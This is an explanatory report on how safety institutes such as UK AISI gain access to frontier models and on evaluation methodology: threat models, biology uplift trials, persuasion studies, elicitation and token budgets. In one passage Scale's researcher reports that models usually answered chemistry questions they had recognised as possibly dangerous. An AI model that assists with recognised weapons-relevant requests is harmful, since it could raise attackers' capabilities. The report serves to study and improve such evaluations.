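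In August 2024 the American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. Later that year it and AISI tested a model from each company together. Hatheway's *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (2026) notes that the American institute, by then called CAISI, still worked through voluntary agreements in May 2026. It had by then announced work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. In June, Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported that White House officials had told CAISI to take the announcement down.

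De Zoete calls AISI's agreements with the major developers "long-standing arrangements to test models". Britain also published memorandums of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025, but these are broad statements of intent that do not bind the companies.

Outsiders usually can't find out the detailed terms of access, such as how many days the testers must get, whether the developer has to switch off the safeguards, or who can delay a publication. The statement that an institute "tested the model before release" could describe three days with an ordinary interface or a month with the safeguards off, so it is weak evidence unless the institute also reports which version it had and for how long.

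### The dispute of autumn 2026

In June 2026 the US government temporarily restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. A minister told the House of Lords, in a debate recorded in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, that AISI had been able to test both. But the restrictions showed that the US could cut off foreign users of an American model. In July the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Government must set out strategy to achieve sovereign AI capabilities* cited them as evidence that Britain might not be able to rely on its allies for critical technology.

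Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without supplying it to AISI. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first time AISI had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. The company's launch announcement said only a set of American organisations had access. According to enikos.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek account of Politico's later reporting, the announcement also said Anthropic was working with the US government to widen access to other partners, including foreign ones, as soon as possible. British officials told the Financial Times they saw a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies.

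Within days, on 9 September, the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked Burnham about the matter in the Commons. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* quotes Burnham discussing AI's risks to national security and its possible benefits, but not AISI's access.

De Zoete addressed it in a letter that month to Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons Business and Trade Committee. He acknowledged that AISI did not have Mythos 5.1 and pointed out that nobody else outside the United States had it either. Mint quotes him as assuring Byrne that AISI's "trusted relationships" let it test models that represent "industry-wide capability jumps". His example was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which AISI had tested before its release. His defence of AISI's record was fair, but it also showed how much AISI relied on those relationships.

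On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior American official said that the government wanted to review the models and secure American systems before the companies shared the models with partners. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. That week Burnham proposed at the United Nations in New York that AISI should take a leading role in AI safety.

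The stated reason makes some sense. A government would want to repair its own systems before more people get a model that can find unknown weaknesses in software. But this justifies only a short delay, and AISI is a much smaller risk than the customers who receive a model at launch.

It is unclear how new the policy was. The American official said it applied to "every new frontier model", while Bloomberg called it a change. AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra a few weeks earlier fits either account, since American agencies may already have finished with that model. It is also unclear how many models AISI missed. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* links the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched on 22 September. By the time of Politico's report, AISI could test those models as a customer, but it could no longer give a warning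 before their release.

AISI regained access in October. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced on 12 October that it was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reported that he had lobbied for the change and that he credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together. LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns* reported that Google had planned to limit Gemini to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts. AISI was therefore again among the few with early access.

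Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, write that access came back after 17 days. That is the time between Politico's report and the Telegraph's report of the reversal on 11 October. AISI had lacked Mythos 5.1 since the start of September, and ministers never confirmed a wider loss, so the figure does not measure how long AISI went without models. Politico had named OpenAI and Anthropic, not Google, so the announced Gemini test does not show that AISI had regained OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The Indian Express notes that Narayan did not list all the models under test. When journalists asked him how long the arrangement would last, he said that a country using someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

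### What the law allows

The European Union has the strongest legal power to test. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, and it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It may do this when a developer's documents are not enough to determine whether it complies with the Act, or to investigate a risk that could affect the whole EU. The Commission can demand access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. If a developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

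The Act does not require companies to send every new model to the Commission for testing and wait for the result before release. Its rules also apply to models on the European market, so they would probably not cover one that a company supplies only to selected American organisations, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1.

Britain has no equivalent power, although ministers have promised legislation. In an earlier reply to MPs, the government committed to binding rules for the most powerful models and to putting AISI on a statutory footing. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, the statutory footing was meant to strengthen AISI's voluntary work with developers. It would have made AISI more secure, but would not necessarily have given it a right to see models. By April 2026 the emphasis had moved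 away from rules for models. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to a question about compulsory safety assessments, Narayan (2026) said that Britain should regulate the vast majority of AI systems at the point of use.

The United States has a formal but voluntary process. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026, tells national security agencies to build a classified test of models' cyber abilities. Any model that exceeds a secret threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks the developer for up to 30 days of access before the model's first release to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the director of the National Security Agency both set the standard and decide which models meet it.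 Nobody outside would be able to catch a mistake. The order also gives no criteria for choosing the trusted partners.

The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the testing framework, but it did not release the document, the measures it would use or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and other officials had already told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the administration put the order into effect. So American agencies may be getting access to models earlier than before, while the public learns less about what they find.

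Companies also have more reason to agree to a voluntary request from the White House than to one from AISI. Turning down AISI risks some bad publicity, while turning down the White House means refusing a government that blocked foreign sales of Anthropic's models only months earlier.

### Whether Britain should compel access

In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* listed the lack of a legal right of access to models among ten gaps in Britain's safeguards. It found that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, or any action when AISI and a company disagree about safety. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* had already called in 2024 for statutory powers to replace the voluntary approach.

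The case for requiring access by law rests on the times when voluntary access failed. AISI reportedly could not get access to some models in 2024, and it did not get access to Mythos 5.1 in 2026. Companies also decide how much to disclose about themselves. In December 2026 Byrne's committee asked Anthropic for the full text of a METR report on how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic declined because the redacted parts were commercially sensitive. Byrne (2026) replied that this justified keeping them from the public, but not from a committee that would read them in confidence. A legal duty could settle such disputes in advance.

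Opponents of compulsory access fear that Britain would lose the cooperation that makes AISI's access valuable. A law can require a developer to open an interface on a given date, but it is harder to write one that makes engineers explain odd results or prepare a special version for a new kind of test. A company facing a regulator has reason to send its lawyers and supply the minimum. There is some support for this fear in AISI's early access to the first Mythos model, whereas Tweakers' *Europese cyberwaakhond kan Mythos 5 na maanden vertraging testen* reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, got Mythos 5 only after a three-month delay.

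That comparison is weak evidence. ENISA does not enforce the AI Act, and the Commission's power to evaluate models began only in August. Tweakers also attributes the earlier limits on access partly to the US government, which may have restricted ENISA's access regardless of European law. AISI's greater expertise and close ties with American agencies could explain its advantage just as well as the absence of regulation. So far there is no good example of a developer becoming less open with a skilled tester because the tester gained legal powers.

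The committee tries to keep both advantages by proposing a new regulator, separate from AISI. According to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the regulator could demand independent checks of safety claims and delay or prohibit a release. AISI would continue to provide technical evidence. The separation would help only if companies believed in it. If they expected everything they showed AISI to reach the regulator, they would be as guarded with AISI as with the regulator.

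A British law would also do little about the problem that arose in September. The committee itself observes that most leading developers are outside Britain's jurisdiction. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, which would give a company that wanted British customers a strong reason to comply. But if the White House told that company not to share the model, it could obey both governments by launching later in Britain or not at all. AISI would still have no model to test, and British users would have to wait too.

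## Deciding what to measure and choosing the test

An institute that has obtained a model, sometimes for only a week, has to decide what it wants to find out. In July 2026, the members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science set out how to do this in *Best Practice*. They wrote it for outside evaluators, many of them new to the work, who use existing tests that a computer can mark.

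### From a decision to a construct

Evaluators should first write down why they are testing, because every later choice depends on it. A company choosing between two models needs a test that ranks them. A government that wants to know whether a model makes cyber attacks easier needs to compare what attackers can do with the model to what they can already do without it. The purpose also determines which errors matter. In the Network's example of a hiring tool, one employer may care most about not missing strong candidates and another about not interviewing weak ones, so they should score the tool differently.

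Evaluators then define the construct, the ability or property they want to measure. The definition should be precise enough to turn into tasks and should state what it excludes. "Skill in biology" is too vague, while "the ability to answer graduate-level science questions" at least makes clear what a score covers. If the construct has several parts, evaluators should measure them separately. For example, the Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories, some with images. A model can get an image question wrong because it misread the image or because it doesn't know the virology. SecureBio, the non-profit that developed the test, reports a separate score for the text-only questions.

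Showing that a test has construct validity is harder. The Network asks evaluators to justify their choice of tasks and scores, compare the test with similar ones and discuss its limits. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, by the research group Epoch AI, looks for this kind of justification in the question sets that companies use to judge whether models could help make biological weapons. It concludes that many questions in one set, WMDP, resemble a science quiz more than laboratory work. This may be because WMDP's designers wanted material for making models "unlearn" dangerous facts. Epoch AI also criticises a test about errors in protocols, the step-by-step instructions for experiments, because a real attacker could look up the correct public version.

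A test also needs external validity, meaning that its results hold outside the test. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires evaluations to demonstrate this. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) gives the example of a product that writes medical documents, which would be better tested by having it summarise consultations than by asking it multiple-choice questions about medicine. A model at the top of a public ranking can still fail when connected to a company's own data and tools.

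Much of the Network's advice builds on an American draft, NIST AI 800-2, which CAISI wrote as a guide to automated benchmark tests. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST asked for public comments on the draft until 31 March 2026. The Network had already published a list of points its members agreed on, and NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) describes that list as reflecting many of CAISI's own efforts. The July document refers readers to the American draft at almost every step and adds advice for outside evaluators, especially on elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's full ability.

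The document leaves out agents, attacks on safeguards, propensity evaluations, assessments that need expert judges, and human uplift studies, which compare people with and without AI help. It also doesn't explain how to build a new test or interpret the results. An institute needs most of these things to judge whether a model is dangerous. The Network warns that automation can push evaluators towards testing whatever a machine can easily mark. Someone could follow the document's guidance carefully and still accurately measure something unimportant.

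### Choosing among existing tests

Free testing software such as AISI's Inspect comes with many public benchmarks. The Network recommends surveying what is available, recording what each benchmark's developers say it measures, and reading some of the questions by hand. If a benchmark measures only something related to the construct, evaluators need evidence for the connection. More questions give a more precise score, and varied questions make one quirk of wording or format less likely to affect the whole result. If others have published results for the same benchmark, a new evaluator can check its results against theirs.

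A benchmark should be neither too hard for current models nor saturated, meaning that the best models already score close to full marks. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for saturated tasks using item response theory, a method from exam design that uses the pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate how hard each question is and how able each test-taker is. They found that many biology tasks no longer provide useful information about new models. Harder tasks still do, and recent models have improved most on difficult tasks that, in theory, matter for real-world risks. An average over the whole benchmark would partly hide that improvement, because scores on the easy tasks barely change.

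Comparing models with humans on a benchmark can also stop being useful before models reach full marks. Epoch AI judged two of the three main biological-risk benchmarks it examined to be largely saturated. The exception was the Virology Capabilities Test. In April 2026 SecureBio gave that test to an unreleased version of GPT-5.5 with the biological content filter switched off. The model scored 52.0%, which leaves plenty of room for improvement but is higher than any expert who had taken the test. The test can still show whether the next model is better, but the experts' scores can no longer indicate how much further improvement would matter in practice.

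Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes the test questions or very similar ones, so that its score partly reflects memory. Evaluators can reduce the risk by keeping questions or answers private, as Scale did with DualChem, the chemistry benchmark it built with the American centre. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a new government programme that tests models on data they have not seen, starting with models that handle both images and text. However, outsiders can't check secret questions for mistakes.

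### How a threat model becomes a test

The Network's members have not agreed on whether evaluations should use a threat model, which describes who could cause which harm, by which steps, and where an AI model would help. The Network's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* leaves this open because some evaluations only measure performance on public benchmarks. But a threat model is hard to do without when testing for dangerous capabilities, because a high score in chemistry is no reason for alarm unless somebody can explain how the ability would contribute to harm.

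An evaluator might worry that a small group with no scientific training could cause an outbreak of disease. The group would have to make a plan, obtain materials, produce a virus and release it. The evaluator asks specialists at which step most attempts would fail. They might choose the laboratory work, since beginners usually learn it from someone more experienced. A chatbot that can answer questions and interpret photographs of a failed experiment might replace part of that teaching. The evaluator can then test the claim that people with no laboratory experience will succeed more often with a chatbot than with the internet alone.

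Nobody can responsibly test this with a dangerous virus, so the evaluator needs a harmless task that requires similar skills. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) used five. Participants had to measure small volumes of liquid, grow cells, join pieces of DNA, produce a harmless virus of a kind used in gene therapy, and measure RNA. Growing the cells, joining the DNA and producing the virus formed the core sequence. The researchers set a goal for each task but gave no instructions. They set pass marks, such as the share of cells that had to be alive after repeated rounds of growth. After the trial, but before they learned which participants had used a model, they lowered the pass mark for producing the virus.

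Every step from the harm to the task involves an assumption. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain, and participants did the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project. If obtaining materials is the main obstacle, even a perfect measurement of laboratory skill would reveal little about the danger. A threat model about trained biologists would need a different test, perhaps one in which specialists judge research plans that biologists write with an AI model's help.

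### What each kind of test costs and proves

The cheapest tests usually give the weakest evidence about what would happen in the world.

| Kind of test | Cost and speed | What a strong result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | Cheap and quick once experts have written them | The model has the relevant knowledge | Whether anyone could put that knowledge to use |
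| Long answers with a marking rubric | Experts must write the rubric and check the marking, but repeat runs are quick | The model can produce a complete plan or explanation | Whether a person could carry it out |
| Agent tasks | Engineers must build a working environment, and each run takes longer | The model can do the digital part of the work itself | Whether the physical part would succeed |
| Human uplift studies | Weeks or months, with participants to recruit and sometimes a laboratory to run | The model helps people of that kind with that task | Whether the result holds for other people, tasks and newer models |

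UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, includes results from several kinds of biology and chemistry test. AISI wrote two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each and gave them to people with doctorates or similar experience, who scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Models first beat the biology experts in early 2024, and the best now exceed the experts' score by up to 60%, which would mean about 61% in biology. On questions about what to do when an experiment goes wrong, the best models score almost 90% higher than experts, who scored 44% in biology.

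For longer answers, AISI asks models to write complete protocols, which a language model marks on a ten-point scale. A score below five means the protocol lacks at least one essential component. Models first produced feasible protocols in late 2024, and AISI had some of them tried in a laboratory to check that the scale was meaningful. This check matters because automatic marking can make errors that are hard to see. *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* (Persaud, Lee and colleagues, 2025) says its own marker for biology answers needs a more rigorous accuracy study before firm conclusions can be drawn about it.

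Agent tasks gave less dramatic results. AISI asked models with web search and biology software to design plasmids, circular pieces of DNA used in genetic engineering. The models could find the right sequences online but struggled to complete a whole design. For example, they put the parts in the wrong order. A question about plasmids might have missed this weakness, which appears only when a model has to carry out several steps in a row.

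AISI also measured how much models help people. The odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus were 4.7 times as high for non-experts who used a frontier model as for people who used only the internet. The confidence interval, from 2.8 to 7.9, excludes a small effect. But the participants only had to write the protocol, not follow it. AISI also says that in its internal studies novices succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more did better. This is weaker evidence than the protocol study because AISI gives no figures and does not say how a comparison group did.

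Uplift studies are slow in other fields too. AISI commissioned a trial with 157 participants to test how much AI helps less skilled attackers with cyber attacks. The trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026, according to RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*.

DualChem is much faster to run, but it is less clear what it measures. Scale's research lead, Madhu Sehwag, told FedScoop that her team wanted to study how much a model could help a novice. The models Scale tested generally answered about half of the 600 questions correctly, and the best answered about 67% correctly. Those scores measure the models' accuracy, but a novice would also have to ask a useful question and act on the answer. Without a score for human chemists, it is also hard to say whether 67% is high. Sehwag was most surprised that models usually answered a question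 even when they had recognised that it might serve a dangerous purpose. Whether they answered also did not depend on how a question's risk compared with its benefit.

### Persuasion

Evaluators studying persuasion can measure the effect itself, because it is a change in someone's mind. AISI had people discuss political issues with language models and measured their attitudes before and after, with a control group. The study, published in *Science*, had more than 76,000 participants. This large sample let the researchers compare many models and methods of persuasion, even though a single conversation usually shifts opinion only a little.

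Larger models were more persuasive, but additional training in persuasion mattered more than size. With that training, small open-source models could rival much larger ones, so the ability is not limited to companies that can afford the biggest models. The most effective instruction told models to fill the conversation with facts and evidence, but it also made them less accurate. Evaluators who tested persuasiveness and accuracy separately could miss this trade-off.

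However, the participants had agreed to discuss politics with a model, which voters may not do in ordinary life. AISI separately surveyed nearly 2,500 British voters about their ordinary use of chatbots. Of those who used chatbots, 32% had used one to research election topics in the week before the 2024 general election, equivalent to 13% of eligible voters. In experiments, chatbots and internet searches were almost equally effective at increasing people's belief in accurate information and reducing their belief in misinformation.

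These results are compatible with the persuasion study, because a model told to change someone's mind can do so, while one that answers a voter's questions may simply inform them. The persuasion study is more relevant to an institute worried about a covert influence campaign, and the comparison with internet searches is more relevant to one worried about voters who rely on chatbots for news. AISI acknowledges that other research has found larger effects on belief in misinformation.

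### High scores and a null result in the laboratory

The trial by Hong and colleagues is the most serious challenge to the external validity of biology question scores. It ran in Massachusetts from June to August 2025 with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the safety classifiers that block dangerous answers, so those filters could not explain a failure. Participants worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions, and the staff who assessed their samples did not know who had used a model.

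Only four people with models (5.2%) and five with just the internet (6.6%) completed the core sequence, a difference too small to mean anything. More people with models succeeded at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), but this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

An on-screen study by Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a very different result. The researchers gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, and they beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. Both studies used models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so the difference in results probably comes mostly from the tasks and the participants.

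The gap may mean that question scores exaggerate how useful models are to novices. Laboratory work requires manual skill and trained observation, and participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Experts write benchmark questions in precise technical language, whereas a beginner may not know what to ask or may miss a wrong answer. In the DNA task, models often suggested incorrect sequences and materials, and participants with access to models requested the correct materials no more often than those without. Zhang and colleagues' study also partly resembles a benchmark. The models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help, so a participant could do well by passing on the model's answer.

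But the laboratory trial may also have missed a real benefit. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish the core sequence. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with models got further at 21 of the 22 tracked steps, and they successfully grew cells about six days sooner. Participants had only four hours of training in using language models, and 40% of those with models never uploaded an image. More skilled users might have got more out of the same models. An earlier pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), compared ChatGPT o1 plus the internet with the internet alone, and was also too small for a statistically significant result.

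When Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks, they estimated that a model makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They did this analysis after seeing that few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had planned. Still, it makes a fourfold benefit in the laboratory, like the one on screen, unlikely for novices using those models. It does not rule out a smaller benefit that would matter over a long project. If success at one step did not affect the next, a 1.4-fold improvement at each of three steps would multiply to about 2.7.

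People also disagree about who should take part. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that help for experts matters more and will become dangerous sooner, because experts have less left to learn. SecureBio's specialists reached a similar view of GPT-5.5 after about 22 hours of conversation with it. The model tended to give general direction but withhold practical details. They thought this would probably limit its help to novices, but that it might still help experienced people plan. But there are far more novices than virologists, so even a small rise in novices' chances could add many potential attackers. Hong and colleagues' trial tested only novices, so an institute should not use it to dismiss the threat from experts.

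A larger trial with current models and better-trained users would help to settle how much models help novices. Hong and colleagues suggest running bigger pilots first to learn how many people succeed without AI, and recording progress step by step instead of only counting those who finish. But their trial lasted eight weeks, and SecureBio had GPT-5.5 for only one week before its release. Institutes will therefore have to base most decisions about a new model on questions and agent tasks, and use occasional laboratory trials to learn how far they can trust the scores.

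## Drawing out what a model can do and stating the error

A score on a question set or an agent task depends on the tester as well as the model. A model can fail a task it has the skill to complete because its tools are broken, the instructions are vague, it refuses, or the tester limits how much it may write. A pass rate does not distinguish these failures from a lack of ability.

Refusals and faulty tool use are common enough in tests to matter. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review of 6,390 records of agents at work in the institute's tests, which found both. A hosting company may also make a model perform worse than the developer's own copy by compressing it to save money or by cutting the amount of text it can take in at once. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises testers to compare their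 early results with the developer's published scores and investigate any large gap.

A low score is therefore good evidence of inability only if the testers made a serious effort to raise it. *The Elicitation Game* reports that researchers have drawn hidden abilities out of models in many cases, sometimes long after release. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from July 2025, cites research in which methods applied after training improved performance as much as training with five to twenty times the computing power would have.

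### Elicitation step by step

AISI wrote its protocol because its teams' methods were inconsistent and often failed to carry over from one model or task to another. The second half of the Network's best-practice document covers many of the same topics.

Testers first decide which kind of user to imitate. Attackers differ in how well they can write prompts, how much they know about the subject and how much computing power they can buy. A set-up that took specialists three months to build shows what a hostile state might get from a model, but it exaggerates what a teenager would get within a week.

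Next they need a baseline, which is the score with a plain prompt and ordinary settings. Without it, nobody can tell whether later work improved the score. A small pilot on a few tasks exposes the worst bugs while they are still easy to fix.

The testers then divide the tasks into three groups. The Network suggests an exploratory set of two to five tasks to try out by hand, a tuning set of 70–80% of the tasks for comparing prompts and settings, and an evaluation set of 20–30% that nobody looks at until tuning is over. Only the evaluation set counts towards the reported score. In a benchmark of 100 questions, this leaves about 25 for the final score, too few for a precise result. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb, and a tester with a large benchmark can tune on a much smaller share.

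Testers can then start tuning by clearing up ambiguous instructions, changing the format, or asking the model to plan and break the task into parts. They can give it tools such as a command line, a programming environment or a web browser. To use tools well, a model needs a scaffold, the software that passes its commands to the tools, returns the results and lets it continue. Testers can also have the model write several answers and pick the best, or have several copies of it criticise one another. They also adjust the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long a model works on a problem before it answers.

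Many attempts will still fail, and testers have to decide which failures to correct. METR's guidelines (2024) distinguish spurious failures, such as those caused by a broken tool, from real ones. Testers may correct spurious failures even during the final test. They can patch the run, fix the cause and start again, or count the run as a success. The last option is the riskiest, since the model might have failed later anyway. Testers should try to reduce real failures during tuning, but must not correct any that remain in the final test.

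Throughout, testers log what they changed, why, and what happened to the score, including changes that did not help. The Network also asks them to keep the full record of each run, along with the model version, hosting company, code version and settings, and to label the run as debugging, tuning or final. Two runs with identical settings can still differ, even when the model's "temperature", which controls the randomness of its word choice, is set to zero. This is partly because of how hosting companies batch requests.

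The Network gives no rule for when to stop tuning, although the choice affects the result. A tester who wants a model to look safe can stop early, and one who wants it to look dangerous can keep tuning until something works. Testers could prevent this by fixing the effort in advance, such as two engineers for one week. They could also agree to stop once several changes in a row have improved the tuning score by less than its margin of error. As AISI points out, a pass rate does not show how much each additional unit of engineering would improve it, so a report should state the stopping rule and the effort along with the score.

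### Tuning too far

Overfitting, the opposite error to weak elicitation, happens when testers adapt the set-up so closely to particular tasks that the score would fall on new ones. The most obvious example is a hint in the prompt that solves one task and is useless for others.

Testers can also overfit without adding any hints, by choosing the best of many results. Suppose a tester tries 20 prompts that are equally good, and chance moves each score independently by about 5 points either way. The highest of the 20 scores will, on average, be about 9 points too high because of luck. Running the chosen prompt once on the untouched evaluation set removes this bias, but only if the tester doesn't tune again after seeing the result.

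Unequal effort can also distort comparisons. If testers spend a month on one model and a day on another, the difference in scores partly reflects the difference in effort. The Network says scoring must be the same for every model, but prompts may differ when the aim is to find each model's best performance. A fair comparison of best performance would give each model the same amount of tuning instead of the same prompt.

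### How much a token budget changes the score

Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes, and a token budget limits how many it may use on one task. Testers set budgets to keep tests affordable and comparable. The exact limit now matters more than it did, at least for cyber attacks. It used to matter little because models lost track of long tasks and wasted any extra tokens.

In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported a study with the security firm Irregular. Each organisation tested frontier models released in or before November 2025 on some of its private cyber tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, 10 to 50 times what such tests usually allow. When a model's record of its work grew too long, AISI's software condensed it so that the model could continue. The larger budgets helped both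 older and newer models, but the newer ones gained more. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to AISI's success rate. Going from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million takes a little over four doublings, and another four would bring the budget to 800 million, so each equal improvement costs more than the last. Runs at 50 million tokens were still fairly cheap, averaging about $10 and never reaching $60. At the average price, running 71 tasks five times each would cost about $3,550, which many criminals could also afford.

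The study covered only cyber tasks, had too few runs to estimate exact success rates, and could not fully separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's. AISI researchers then tried the same approach in other subjects. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested three generations of models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five public benchmarks. Each model attempted each task ten times, five times with feedback on whether each submitted answer was right and five times without.

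| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget per task (tokens) | Budget tested | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| TerminalBench | Work in a command line | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many subjects | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
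| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The gains on mathematics and expert questions differed widely between models, and the mathematics figure comes from only 12 problems. But the table shows that a larger token budget doesn't always help much, since a medical answer hardly improved with more than 600 times as many tokens. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that extra tokens help when a model can use them to search, check its work and revise it.

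AISI's *More compute, more capability* summarises these results and reports that raising budgets from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. This figure differs from the table because it uses a different starting point. Published tests of these benchmarks often already allow many millions of tokens, so most of the improvement comes before the usual limit. A tester who stopped at 1 million to save money would miss it.

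The effect is larger in AISI's estimates of how long a cyber task models can handle. AISI measures a task's length by how long a skilled human would need, and then finds the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the best models, that length was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. The larger budget also makes models seem to improve faster. AISI had earlier estimated, with the smaller budget, that the length doubled every 4.7 months. For models of the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper with the larger budget, so the doubling time is about three-eighths shorter.

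AISI's explanation is that longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. For 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own cyber tasks, it compared the fewest tokens used in a successful attempt with the time a human would take, and found that the two rose together. Its figures for this relationship are not quite consistent. It says the tokens needed rise in proportion to human time or more slowly, which would mean that an hour-long task needs at most 60 times as many as a one-minute task. But it also says that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens and an hour-long one millions. The general pattern is plausible, but these figures are not reliable enough to set a budget for a week-long task.

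### Extra attempts and feedback

How a model uses its budget also affects its score. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit an answer, reconsider and submit again. On Humanity's Last Exam, this raised success by 25.2 points when the model learned whether each answer was right and by 9.3 points when it did not. Such feedback is realistic for hacking, where an attacker usually knows whether a break-in worked, but less so for questions about history or medicine.

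The main analysis counted a success if any submission was right, even in the runs without feedback. When the researchers counted only the first or last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks. On HealthBench, models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. A user who could not recognise the good answer would get less from the model than the main score suggests.

A tester can also divide one large budget among several fresh attempts. Splitting it ten ways raised the chance of at least one success from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 63% to 65% on FrontierMath, where each attempt needs more time to make progress. Newer models gained less from the split. Three of the six models did worse on FrontierMath with ten short attempts than with one long one.

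### Reading a capped score

When a score is still rising at the budget limit, it is a lower bound on what the model can do. AISI's earlier finding that models could not complete a plasmid design, for example, applies to the tools and budget they had at the time. Readers of any agent test need to know the budget limit and whether the score levelled off before the model reached it.

McFadyen and colleagues check whether a model's score has levelled off by comparing its score at the full token budget with its score at half that budget. They divide the difference by log₁₀(2), or about 0.30, to get the gain per tenfold increase in tokens, and treat a gain of less than one point as weak growth. For example, if a hypothetical model scored 40% at 25 million tokens and 43% at 50 million, the gain per tenfold increase would be 3 ÷ 0.30, or about 10 points, so 43% would not be its limit. By this measure,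 all ten models tested on AISI's short cyber tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens.

A flat curve is better evidence of a limit, but it can also come from a bad scaffold or a cap on turns. McFadyen and colleagues used one simple scaffold throughout and regard their results as a conservative lower bound.

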